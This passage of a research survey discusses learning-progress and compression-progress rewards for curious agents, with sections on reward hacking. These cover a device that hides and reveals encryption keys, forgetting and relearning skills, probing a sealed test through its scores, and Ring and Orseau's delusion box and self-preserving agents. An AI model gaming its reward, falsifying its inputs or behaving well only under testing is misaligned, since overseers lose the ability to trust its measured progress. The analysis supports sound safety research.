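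R-Zero is more exposed to error because it uses the solver's majority answers as its answer key. Selvendran and Zhang note that the accuracy of these answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds of training, and that the model's performance declined after the third. Questions to which the solver gives conflicting answers may be usefully hard or badly posed, and R-Zero's reward cannot distinguish the two.

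Selvendran and Zhang added a reward for questions on which three solvers disagree. This improved results on competition mathematics by 1.34 percentage points but lowered them by 0.60 points on easier problems, and they tested it for only one round. The reward may not solve the problem of bad questions, because it reaches its maximum whenever each solver settles on a different answer, even if the question has no correct answer.

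Other successors change different parts of the process. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the writer a few human examples. *DARC* (2026) points out that the writer's estimate of difficulty becomes outdated whenever the solver learns, so the problems can swing between too easy and too hard. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that R-Zero's reward measures how confused the solver is, which is a weak indicator of whether a problem would help the solver learn to use tools.

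Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, return to rewarding measured progress. Their system, SOAR, rewards the writer when its problems help the solver improve on a separate set of mathematics questions that the model had failed in all 128 initial attempts. They report that this avoids the instability and loss of variety common with other self-play rewards, and that a problem's clarity and structure mattered more than whether its answer was correct.

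Under SOAR, a coin-toss problem should earn no reward on average, because practising it does not help with the real questions. The drawbacks are that someone must supply real questions with known answers, and that the solver must train on the new problems before the writer can receive its reward.

### Learnable but pointless tasks

Even when progress is measured by success, an agent can keep pursuing an endless series of trivial tasks that it can learn. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Language-model self-play has a similar problem. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes how the model that writes the questions can produce ones that look different but require the same reasoning skills, or return to old questions in later rounds.

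Zhang and colleagues tested their objection in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, mostly repetitions such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that counted as too hard and always had a success rate of zero. The table shows typical results from ten runs of 100 million steps. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

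| Choice of task | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | All tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Progress only | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Progress and a language model's judgement | 14 | 82 | 78% |

Learning progress alone handled the impossible tasks well, and these made up 91% of the list. But it could not separate the interesting tasks from the boring ones, and there were six boring tasks for every interesting one.

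The remedy, OMNI, uses a language model to pick out the tasks people would find interesting. In Crafter, the model was GPT-3. Its prompt included the goal of learning as many interestingly different skills as possible, a list of tasks the agent already did well, and examples of good choices. OMNI then multiplied the weight of each boring task by 0.001. With this filter, the agent learned more tasks even when the boring ones were counted, probably because many tasks used the same skills. The language model's choices worked almost as well as the researchers' labels.

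In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the agent learned eight tasks with the filter and four with progress alone. In a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks, GPT-4 also invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The OMNI agent learned 13 tasks there, and the progress-only agent learned two. However, the progress-only agent had to choose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, so OMNI's advantage may have come more from proposing suitable tasks than from avoiding boring ones.

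These experiments show that pointless tasks slow an agent down, but not that they trap it permanently. The Crafter agent that used progress alone still learned nine of the 15 interesting tasks, and its list of boring tasks was finite. The researchers also decided in advance which tasks were boring, which may be harder elsewhere because repetition is sometimes useful. Even in Crafter, an agent must complete some simple tasks several times before it can attempt harder ones.

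OMNI relies on an outside language model to judge tasks. Someone has to describe the tasks and the agent's abilities in words, and the model has to judge the tasks again as the agent learns. As the number of tasks grows, the full list no longer fits in the prompt, so a successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), compares each new task only with the most similar earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues expect the judge to become less reliable if a system optimizes for its ratings. A task generator trained to produce "interesting" tasks might learn to produce ones that the language model rates as interesting but that aren't. They suggest correcting the judge with human feedback as often as necessary, which would require people to keep supervising the agent's choice of tasks.

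The filter also stops working if the agent runs out of interesting tasks on which it can progress. After reducing the weights of the boring tasks, OMNI rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. If the agent is still progressing only on boring tasks, the rescaling cancels the penalty and the agent goes back to practicing them.

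## What does compression progress reward?

An agent that memorizes a telephone directory keeps improving its recall, so prediction progress and competence progress both reward it. Compression progress rewards the agent only when it finds a shorter description of everything it has experienced. Memorizing an entry does not shorten that description, because the agent has to store the same digits either way.

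A 15-character Python program, or 120 bits, can print a string of 1,000 alternating binary digits (010101…). If the 1,000 digits instead record tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no shorter way to reproduce them than to list them. There are far fewer short programs than strings of this length, so fewer than one in 500 such strings can be shortened by 10 bits or more.

Most experience lies between these extremes. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a good code can record 1,000 tosses in only about 470 bits. In general, an event that the agent gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so better predictions mean shorter descriptions.

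A fair count of bits must also include the model that makes the predictions. Otherwise an agent could copy its whole history into the model and appear to have compressed it to nothing. The minimum description length principle therefore adds the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to describe the data using the model.

### Schmidhuber's definition

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines the reward as the number of bits saved:

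i = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the agent's entire history, including its latest observation, and C is the length of that history in bits when compressed by the compressor p. Both compressors must compress the same history.

Suppose an agent watches a light that flashes in an alternating pattern, then one that flashes at random. The figures below are invented and leave out the few bits needed to record how long each stretch lasted.

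| Stage | Old compressor | New compressor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works out the rule behind 1,000 alternating flashes | 1,000 bits | 120 bits | 880 |
| It watches 1,000 more alternating flashes | 120 bits | 120 bits | 0 |
| It watches 1,000 random flashes | 1,120 bits | 1,120 bits | 0 |

Data the agent already knows add nothing to the compressed length before or after learning, and noise adds the same amount to both. Schmidhuber's examples are an agent that always stays in the dark and one that sits in front of a screen of white noise. Neither agent can make further progress, so both should get bored.

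The subtraction is essential because an agent rewarded for compressibility itself could simply sit in the dark, as *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes. Some researchers do reward compressibility, for other purposes. In one version of *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (2023), the agent earns more reward when the compression program bzip2 needs fewer bytes to encode the positions of a set of objects. The agent built regular shapes and patterns, but a finished pattern keeps earning the same reward for as long as it stands.

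An agent can earn a little reward from noise at first, while its predictions are still wrong. If it believes a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time, it needs an average of 1.74 bits to encode each toss, but only 1 bit once it has corrected its belief. Mittal and Gupta (2026) prove in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* that the total reward from noise is limited if the agent always measures its progress on the same test data. The total cannot exceed the difference between the model's initial code length and the entropy of the source, which is 0.74 bits per toss for this coin.

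### Red boxes and blue boxes

An agent can also learn where to expect progress. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains a white noise generator. Only opening red boxes brings rewards, so the agent just has to learn the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box.

This policy directs the agent to places it has never visited. A record of past errors in each box could not do that, because an unopened box has no record. The agent succeeds because it learns to associate progress with a colour, and it would fail if nothing visible distinguished the two kinds of box.

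The same policy could become a fixation. Compression progress prevents endless reward from memorization, but it still allows endless reward from a series of small discoveries. If the supply of red boxes never runs out and each pattern saves a few bits, the agent can keep opening them indefinitely, whether or not the patterns are useful. If all the patterns follow a common rule, a good enough compressor will eventually find it, and further boxes will then bring little reward. Without a common rule, the reward gives the agent no reason to stop.

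### Old data and computing time

Most measures of learning progress in practical agents use recent errors in predicting the next observation. Compression progress covers the agent's whole history, so the agent can also earn a reward without new observations, by finding a better explanation of things it saw long ago. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that shortens the description of every recorded falling apple.

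Scoring the whole history also discourages forgetting. If an update saves 50 bits on today's observations but adds 80 bits to the description of last week's, the reward is −30. Scoring only today's observations would give a reward of 50.

Computing time can count as well. Schmidhuber suggests the measure

C = l(p) + log₂ τ

where l(p) is the length in bits of a program that reproduces the history and τ is the number of steps it takes to run. Saving one bit is then worth as much as halving the running time. A 100-bit program that takes about a million steps scores 120, while a 105-bit program that takes about a thousand scores 115. An agent that replaced the first with the second would earn 5 bits for an explanation that is longer but much faster.

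Compression progress is closely related to information gain. *VIME* (2016) shows that, for an ideal Bayesian learner, information gain is the divergence of the learner's new beliefs from its old ones, and compression progress is the same divergence with its arguments swapped. If an observation moves an agent from 50:50 between two hypotheses to 80:20, its information gain is 0.28 bits and its compression progress is 0.32 bits.

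### What working systems measure

The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that reproduces the history. That program's length is the history's Kolmogorov complexity, which no procedure can calculate in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, including those still running, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. Any program that reproduces the history sets an upper limit on its complexity, so a real agent can lower its estimate by finding a shorter program, but it seldom knows how much further it could go.

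What counts as noise depends on the agent's predictor. The digits of π look random to a statistical predictor, although a very short program computes them all. An agent with a statistical predictor would get no reward from the digits and would move on, as it would from static.

Testing two compressors on a lifetime of data also takes too long to do often. Schmidhuber suggests leaving some of this work to occasional "sleep" phases, so the reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it. The systems he and his colleagues built used simpler measures. The 1991 system rewarded the agent for reducing prediction error. A 1995 system measured how far each observation changed the agent's predictions, and it explored better than random action did.

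Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber developed a system with two opposing modules that wrote small programs and bet on what the programs would do. When their predictions differed, the system ran the program, and the losing module gave up reward to the winner. Each module could therefore win bets only by using regularities that the other had not yet learned. Schmidhuber reports that the systems he built from 1991 onward collected task rewards substantially faster when they also received intrinsic rewards.

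Standard compression programs such as bzip2 need less computation, but their rules never change, so the old and new compressors are identical and compression progress is always zero. *Coherence Progress* proposes a measure of interestingness for such fixed compressors. *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* adds that bzip2 works poorly on short strings, such as a list of six objects' positions.

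Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, used the description-length idea to choose a network's training tasks. One of their rewards, complexity gain, measures how many bits a training step adds to the network's weights. They reason that under the minimum description length principle, a network should add bits to its weights only if it saves more bits on the data. A large increase should therefore point to examples from which the network can generalize, though the reward infers the savings rather than measuring them. They also tested rewards based on falling error. Across three sets of tasks, their method sometimes halved the time needed to reach satisfactory performance.

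A network shows false progress when it is tested on an example it has just learned. One proposed remedy is to test it on a fresh example from the same task.

Mittal and Gupta ran one of the few direct tests of compression progress against noise. A model learned to transform coloured grids, choosing its training examples from 24 learnable kinds of puzzle and eight kinds with random answers. Its reward was the drop in the average number of bits it needed to encode the answers to a separate, fixed set of test puzzles. This differs from Schmidhuber's definition, which uses the agent's own history and counts the size of the model. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

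| How the model chose puzzles | Share of training on noise | Accuracy on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable puzzles only | 0% | 39.1% |
| Compression progress | 21.9% | 38.7% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| RND | 25.1% | 37.1% |
| ICM | 17.9% | 34.7% |
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 33.8% |

Compression progress avoided the fixation that prediction error caused. But the agent spent only slightly less time on noise than it did with random choice, partly because the method for choosing puzzles always included some random picks. The advantage in accuracy was also small, as Mittal and Gupta acknowledge, although random choice left little room for improvement. Avoiding noise was not enough by itself, since the agent spent the least time on noise with ICM and still learned less than it did with random choice.

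### Predicting progress before it happens

Past progress shows an agent what was worth studying, but it has to choose what to study beforehand. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore defines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that an agent could learn to predict this progress from experience, but that this is difficult because the correct prediction changes as the agent learns, each measurement may require a full round of training, and it is hard to tell which examples produced an improvement.

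They also doubt that language models can fill the gap, which is how OMNI uses them. A language model can judge what people would find interesting, but people and machines know different things and learn differently. The model also has no special insight into what it could learn to compress next.

The paper asks how much an agent can infer from its progress so far. Imagine searching for ever shorter descriptions of an object, together with everything the agent already knows, while allowing more and more computation. The length stays flat for a while, then drops when the search finds a new regularity. The stagnation length, s, is the distance since the last drop. Under two of the three sets of assumptions that Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider, the chance of any further drop is roughly

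2^(−s)

so each additional unit of stagnation halves it. The number and size of earlier drops hardly matter. Agents such as MAGELLAN, by contrast, choose goals according to how large their recent progress was.

An agent could not use this formula as a timer. Each unit of s is one more bit of model complexity, and the corresponding running time grows faster than any computable function. The exponent also contains an unspecified correction that grows with the logarithm of the object's length, so the formula gives little information about short periods of stagnation.

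The result also depends on what kinds of object the world contains. An agent should expect less further progress if someone typed the data at random than if someone typed a program at random and ran it to produce the data. With 100 bits of complexity still unexplored, expected progress differs between these two cases by a factor of about 2,500. Under the third assumption, which favours objects that are quick to compute, the agent should expect almost no further progress.

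Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the idea by running every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, with a limit of 100,000 steps per program. The systems had about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs. For outputs that several programs could produce, they measured how much shorter the description became as they allowed more steps. In all three systems, the longer the search had gone without finding a shorter description, the less progress remained on average.

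This supports the general pattern, but no agent learned anything or chose what to study. Even in the largest test, the programs were at most 11 instructions long, so there was little to shorten, which may explain some of the decline. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect richer subjects to behave differently. In biology and climate, for example, each discovery seems to reveal new puzzles, and a long history of progress may be a better guide there than the time since the last breakthrough.

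### Art, jokes and science

Schmidhuber also uses compression progress to explain why people enjoy art, humour and science. In his account, an observer finds something beautiful if what they already know lets them describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. A song bores people after ten hearings because they have nothing left to learn from it, while an entirely unfamiliar style can sound like noise. A joke combines familiar ideas so that they suddenly become simpler to describe together. He recalls grinning at himself in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling three balls.

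These explanations are hard to prove wrong, because nobody has measured how many bits a listener saves on a song. If people like it, we can always say they found a new regularity, and if they don't, we can say it was too familiar or too strange. Schmidhuber cites a 2005 experiment in which Baldi and Itti predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier methods had. But they measured how far each image changed an observer's beliefs, which is closer to information gain than to compression progress, and they tested attention rather than enjoyment.

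In 2008 Schmidhuber described his evidence for these ideas as "anecdotal" and proposed a test. Volunteers would try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and rate how rewarding they found the task as they improved. If he is right, the ratings should peak when predictions are improving fastest and fall to zero once the predictions are perfect or stop improving.

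## Can an agent manufacture progress to collect the reward?

The agents in the noise tests could choose what to watch, but most of them could not create anything new to learn. A more capable agent could build its own puzzles, or let its skills lapse and then recover them, and collect a reward for progress each time. In both cases, the agent receives no penalty when its error, or the length of its records, goes up, and then earns a reward for bringing it down.

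### Hidden keys

The best-known example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Schmidhuber presented compression progress there as the principle behind science, art and humour, in a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) live-blogged. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected during the questions, as he recalled in a 2016 talk published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He granted that science helps an agent compress its data, but said the agent would earn far more reward by building a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

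Suppose the device picks a random 256-bit key, hides it, and uses it to encrypt a million 1s. The result looks like a million coin tosses, so the agent needs about a million bits to record it. Then the device displays the key. The agent can now replace the whole stream with a short note that it is a million 1s encrypted with this key. The displayed key is part of the agent's history, so it takes up 256 bits whether or not the agent has made this discovery. The agent therefore saves almost a million bits, minus the length of the cipher program, which it has to store only once. The device then repeats the process with another key.

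Schmidhuber's reward is calculated by comparing the old and new compressors on the same history, so the arrival of the scrambled stream doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and only the later saving affects it. Over its lifetime, an agent cannot save more bits than it has received. The device comes close to this limit, yielding almost one bit of reward for every bit the agent observes, so no programme of scientific research could yield much more per bit.

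An agent can create new data without abusing the reward. Schmidhuber describes curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" regular data, and a composer creates such data. But here the only regularity is one the device has just hidden, and what the agent learns about one key is useless for the next. By the definitions used so far, the agent's behavior is both reward hacking and fixation.

The 2026 theory of interestingness does not exclude this either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish pure noise, observations with a pattern of their own, and observations that shorten the description of what the agent already knows, and they consider the last kind the most interesting. A revealed encryption key is of that kind, since it is a string of random bits that makes a million earlier bits compressible. They acknowledge that their measure ignores content, and suggest that a mature agent could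 learn which kinds of content tend to bring progress. But such an agent might well learn to favor encryption devices. Their paper does not discuss Yudkowsky's objection, and his account includes no reply from Schmidhuber.

The objection is an argument about which behaviour would score highest, and it rests on several assumptions. The agent must plan far enough ahead to value a device that does not yet exist and have enough control over its surroundings to build one. It must not know the key in advance, so the device has to generate it. The agent must also be unable to break the cipher but able to use the key once it appears.

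Yudkowsky does not expect ordinary testing to reveal the problem. A weak agent may behave well throughout its development only because it cannot find or carry out the better strategy. Designers are also likely to miss the problem, because they tend to consider only strategies that seem sensible to them. If they discover the device and forbid it, he expects a capable agent to move to the closest strategy still allowed.

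A much weaker agent could manufacture progress without cryptography. A switch that brings up a new simple pattern with each press, like the coin that someone replaces every 100 tosses, also allows endless progress. The agent only has to learn by trial and error that pressing the switch leads to reward.

### Does a revealed key count as a discovery?

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Moshe Looks (2010) discusses a similar example, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits that looks random. An agent records the sequence, then looks up the seed and replaces the sequence with it. The saving can be arbitrarily large, although most people would find the exercise very dull.

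Whether the agent earns anything depends on how it measures the length of a description. Before seeing the seed, it could already have described the sequence with a short program that tries every seed until one reproduces the first few digits. If running time doesn't count toward the length, that program is about as good as knowing the seed, so looking up the seed earns nothing. If running time counts on a logarithmic scale, as Schmidhuber has suggested, the agent is rewarded only for the time the seed saves. In Rayhawk's example this comes to about log₂ n bits.

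The same reasoning applies to the million encrypted 1s. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys takes about 2²⁶⁴ steps, and decrypting the stream with the right key takes about 2²⁰, so knowing the key saves roughly 240 bits on the logarithmic scale.

| What the agent counts | Reward when the key appears |
|---|---|
| Program length only, with unlimited time to run it | About 0 |
| Program length plus the logarithm of running time | About 240 bits |
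| Program length, using only programs the agent can finish running | Almost 1,000,000 bits |

A real agent belongs in the last row because no computer could try that many keys. Looks points out that the problem disappears for an agent with unlimited computing power, but Schmidhuber proposed compression progress for agents with limited computing power.

Looks suggests weighting data so that an agent earns reward for compressing pictures of faces or the knowledge in books, but none for compressing a pseudorandom sequence. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. Like the language model that judges tasks in OMNI, the weights depend on an outside judgment of what is worth learning, and the agent's reward is only as good as that judgment. Looks thanks Schmidhuber for helpful discussion but reports no answer from him.

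Looks is also concerned about timing. Standard agents discount a reward r that is t steps away to r · γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. People and many animals come closer to r / (1 + t), which is called hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter offered 5 bits of progress now or 8 bits one step later values the options at 5 and 4, so it takes the smaller reward. Ten steps earlier, it would have valued them at 0.45 and 0.67 and preferred the larger. Looks uses this to explain why people like experiences with rationed rewards. An artificial agent with the same habit could plan to work on a hard problem and then, when the time came, reveal another key instead. Exponential discounting prevents this reversal because both values shrink by the same factor as the delay grows.

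### Forgetting and relearning

An agent that cannot build anything may still be able to make itself worse at a skill. Suppose its error on that skill is 0.1. It practises other things until the error rises to 0.9, then returns to the skill and brings the error back down to 0.1.

| Reward | While forgetting | While relearning | One cycle | 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
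| Clipped progress | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Absolute progress | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 160 |

Forgetting and relearning skills for reward takes far less ability than the encryption device does. The agent has to use one network for several skills, so that new training overwrites old, and control what it practises. It doesn't need a plan, because trial and error will reinforce a rewarding cycle that it enters by accident.

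Something close to this happened with a trained agent in OpenAI's Minecraft experiments. When the curriculum responded only to improvement, groups of skills rose and fell in cycles that nobody had planned. But the curriculum only followed recent changes in success, and nothing suggests that it let skills lapse so that the agent could relearn them.

Rewarding absolute progress stopped those cycles of forgetting and relearning, even though it gives twice as much reward for each one. It worked because the curriculum chose tasks by their latest scores, so it returned to a skill before the agent had lost much of it. An agent that planned to maximize its total reward would have a reason to let the skill decay further first.

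Mittal and Gupta deliberately cycled a model between a better and a worse state. Clipped progress added up to 1.42, although the model ended slightly worse than it began. Signed progress added up to −0.07, exactly the change in the model's performance.

Signed progress always matches the overall change if the test stays the same. Writing E₀ for the first error and E_T for the last, the rewards are

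(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_{T−1} − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

Each error in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the error cannot fall below zero, the total cannot exceed E₀, no matter how long the agent runs or how often it forgets.

Discounting removes the exact cancellation but leaves no profit in forgetting. With a discount factor γ and an agent that runs indefinitely, the total becomes

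E₀ − (1 − γ) · (E₁ + γE₂ + γ²E₃ + …)

The agent maximizes this by getting its error down early and keeping it down.

Schmidhuber's compression reward also penalizes forgetting but not adding new data. Each stream from the encryption device lengthens the history on which the compressor is tested, and the agent then earns reward by compressing that longer history better. Because the test grows between steps, the error at the end of one step no longer cancels the error at the start of the next when the rewards are summed.

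### Scoring progress on a sealed test

Mittal and Gupta propose to close both routes with a fixed test, in an arrangement they call a sealed audit. The agent may choose its training data freely, but its reward is the signed drop in error on a separate set of examples. It cannot select, alter or inspect those examples, and learns about them only through its scores. The encryption device would earn no reward unless the test happened to contain encrypted streams.

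With a perfect test, the sum above shows that total reward equals true improvement. A real test has a limited number of examples, and a model can do better on them than it would in general. Mittal and Gupta prove that

total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

where Δ is the largest gap between test error and true error for any model the agent could arrive at. The gap counts twice because it can flatter the agent at the end and work against it at the start. Everything in between cancels, so the possible amount of false progress doesn't grow with time. They checked the core of the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

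Suppose the agent could arrive at any of N models, and the error on one example lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R · √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

for a test of n examples. In their experiments R was about 4.6. With 1,000 possible models, 512 examples and 95% confidence, Δ is at most 0.47, which allows up to 0.94 of false progress. A hundred times as many examples would reduce this to 0.09. In a test with a limited set of models, the measured gap shrank at almost the predicted rate.

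The formula is much less useful for a large neural network. A million weights of 32 bits each can take 2^32,000,000 different settings, and for that many models the formula gives a Δ of almost 700, although no error can exceed 4.6. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their guarantee is empty if the model can memorize the test. A designer would need a tighter limit on which models training can reach.

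### How the protection fails

To show that the conditions matter, Mittal and Gupta broke them one at a time. They first scored progress on the agent's own training data instead of the sealed test. Progress scored this way totaled about 29 to 30, while progress on the sealed test was 0.72 to 0.74. With the most heavily biased training data, performance on the sealed test got slightly worse.

They also trained a model directly on a test of 24 examples. The model appeared to improve by 2.39, but its error on fresh examples rose by 1.50.

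An agent can exploit a test that it never sees. In another experiment, an attacker received only the overall score for each model it submitted, and used the scores to decide what to try next. The test had 200 examples, and the attacker could request 8,000 scores. Its apparent progress exceeded its real progress by 3.24 on average, and in all 20 runs the excess was above 1.64, the limit the formula gives for 8,000 models chosen in advance. The attacker chose each model based on earlier scores, so it could reach many more than 8,000 models, and the true Δ was larger.

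Limiting the information in the scores stopped the attack. The excess fell to zero when the experimenters rounded the scores, released a score only once, or used a "ladder", which reports a new score only if it clearly beats the best so far. Scoring each model on a fresh random part of the test kept the excess below the limit, but at 1.37 it was still large. Rounding and ladders can also hide small, real improvements from a learning agent.

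A larger test also helped. The attack never crossed the limit when the test had 3,200 examples or more, and it failed against the full-scale version of the puzzles. These results are encouraging for a system that can use a large test and few scores, but an agent that learns for years will need a great many scores.

The experimenters set up all of these failures themselves. These experiments show that a progress reward can overstate learning in each of these ways, but not that an agent working for the reward would discover them.

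Even an intact test may not measure the progress a designer wants. Mittal and Gupta changed a model's score by changing how confident it was, without changing any of its answers. Better-calibrated confidence is a real improvement in prediction, but it adds no correct answers.

### What a sealed test cannot reward

An agent whose reward depends on a sealed test of grid puzzles would earn nothing for discovering a law of chemistry, and it would lose reward if studying chemistry made it worse at the puzzles. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their result does not certify that the test covers everything its designer cares about.

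This is a serious drawback for an open-ended agent, whose purpose is to find things that nobody thought to test. The total reward is also limited, so an agent that has learned everything on the test has no reward left to guide it.

A designer can restore some reward by adding new tests, each worth up to the agent's starting error on it. Ten tests with a starting error of 0.9 each could therefore yield a total reward of 9. But if the agent can influence the tests, for example because its discoveries become new test questions, it can propose encrypted streams and collect the reward for solving them once the key appears. Leaving the choice entirely to the designer limits the agent's curiosity to what the designer thought to test.

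### Agents that alter their own observations

A sealed test also has to stay out of the agent's reach. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers what happens when an agent can change its own inputs. It imagines a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent writes a small program for the box, which can replace any input from the world with anything the agent likes. The paper then examines how four ideal agents with unlimited computing power would use the box.

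An agent that maximizes an external reward would program the box to report the highest reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will do this at the latest when it believes that the box exists with a probability above

1 / (2 − r)

For r = 0.5, that probability is two in three. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would use the box to make the goal appear achieved, if that is quicker than achieving it. An agent that maximizes correct predictions would make the box produce something predictable and would stop receiving information from the world.

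The fourth agent seeks knowledge in the sense of Orseau's early proposal, which means it tries to make observations that it had considered improbable. The agent wrote the program that the box runs, so it can learn little from the box's output and more from the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, and suggest that such an agent may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence.

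Ring and Orseau present these conclusions as "statements" supported by "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. The argument about knowledge-seeking strictly applies only to an agent that already knows how its world works, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box must not be able to produce truly random observations. A box containing a source of randomness would become a noisy television, which can trap this kind of knowledge-seeker but should not trap KL-KSA, the later version that seeks information gain.

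Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. The reward-maximizing agent can already give itself the highest reward, so in the case they analyse it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its code. They argue that an agent with that aim will stop exploring in some environments because exploration might harm it. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, and the threat makes it more cautious, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

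None of the four is rewarded for learning progress. A progress-driven agent would gain little from a box that always shows the same thing, because its prediction error would fall to zero and stay there. It would gain more by programming the box with an endless series of puzzles. An ideal agent could not gain from this, because it would know the answer to any puzzle it wrote. In a practical agent, one network usually chooses the actions while another predicts the results, so the first can set puzzles that the second has not yet solved. If the program in the box generates its own keys, even an agent that remembers all the code cannot predict the output until the program reveals the keys.

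## What does a boredom signal do, and does it make agents give up too soon?

An agent driven by learning progress gets bored only in the sense that its reward runs out. An explicit boredom signal is a separate quantity that pushes the agent away from its current activity. It can lower the activity's value, make the agent refuse it, or end it after a certain time.

In *Specific Machine Curiosity*, Ady (2023) names "cessation when satisfied" as one of five useful properties of curiosity that researchers had not yet explored well in machines.

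The danger is that the same push can drive an agent away from hard work that is about to succeed.

### A second model that learns the agent's habits

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, gave boredom a network of its own. Their agent has a world model P, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. A second model, Q, predicts the next state without knowing which action the agent has chosen, so it can only learn what the agent usually does. The difference between the two predictions is

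D = KL( P(s′ | s, a) ‖ Q(s′ | s) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Boredom, in this design, is the shrinking of D as the second model gets used to the agent's habits. The reward is the amount by which D shrinks:

i = D_before − D_after

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each move always works. While the second model gives each move a probability of one half, D is 1 bit for both. If the agent goes left nine times out of ten, the second model learns to give left a probability of 0.9, and D falls to 0.15 bits for going left but rises to 3.3 bits for going right. The agent can then earn almost nothing more by going left, so it has a reason to try going right.

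Yu and colleagues compare the two parts to a child throwing a ball and a dog catching it. The dog learns where the child tends to throw, and the child has to invent new throws to keep the dog learning. They argue that an agent rewarded for D without the subtraction would settle into a narrow set of actions.

The design is therefore still a kind of learning progress, and it has the familiar weakness that the agent may cycle between behaviours. Once the second model predicts that the agent will go right, going left becomes surprising again, and the agent could get more reward by switching back. Yu and colleagues trained both models on samples from the agent's whole history. This should limit the cycling, because the second model then learns the agent's average behaviour.

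The test environment was a simulated square landscape where one point attracted the agent and several others repelled it. An agent that moved at random got stuck near the attracting point and saw little else. Each agent explored for 30,000 steps, then trained its world model for another 30,000 on the data it had collected. The table shows the world model's error on data from the whole landscape, averaged over 128 runs.

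| Agent | Error after exploring | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal data, no exploration needed | 0.84% | 0.84% |
| Boredom | 1.72% | 1.24% |
| Learning progress of the world model | 1.76% | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied from the boredom agent | 1.76% | 1.30% |
| Random rewards | 2.06% | 1.63% |
| Random actions | 22.27% | 22.15% |

Boredom beat ordinary learning progress by 0.05 percentage points. With so many runs, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is tiny.

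At each step, the agents with copied rewards received a reward that the boredom agent had earned at the same point in its own runs, so their rewards did not depend on their own actions. They still did almost as well as the agent that measured its learning progress. Most of the improvement over random actions may have come simply from rewards that kept changing the agent's policy, which would have helped it escape the attracting point.

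The simulator also contained no randomness, so the experiment did not test how the design handles events such as a coin toss that the agent cannot influence. In principle the design should handle a coin toss correctly, because both models would predict a probability of one half and D would be zero.

### Refusing what it already knows

Refusal is a more direct form of boredom. Hangl, Dunjko and colleagues (2017), in *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing using Active Learning and Creativity*, built a two-armed robot that extends its skills by playing with objects. For example, it starts out able to lift a book that lies in one orientation. It slides a finger along the book to detect its orientation, picks a preparatory behaviour such as rotating the book by 90 degrees, and then tries the lift. Each success makes the robot more likely to choose the same preparation.

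Much of this play is wasted if the robot keeps meeting orientations it can already handle. Hangl and colleagues therefore let it refuse them. The robot's uncertainty in a situation is

Ĥ = −Σ p(b) · log₂ p(b) / log₂ J

where p(b) is the probability that it chooses preparatory behaviour b, and J is the number of behaviours available. Ĥ is 1 when the robot has no preference and 0 when it always makes the same choice. The probability that it is bored is

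p(bored) = 1 − β · Ĥ

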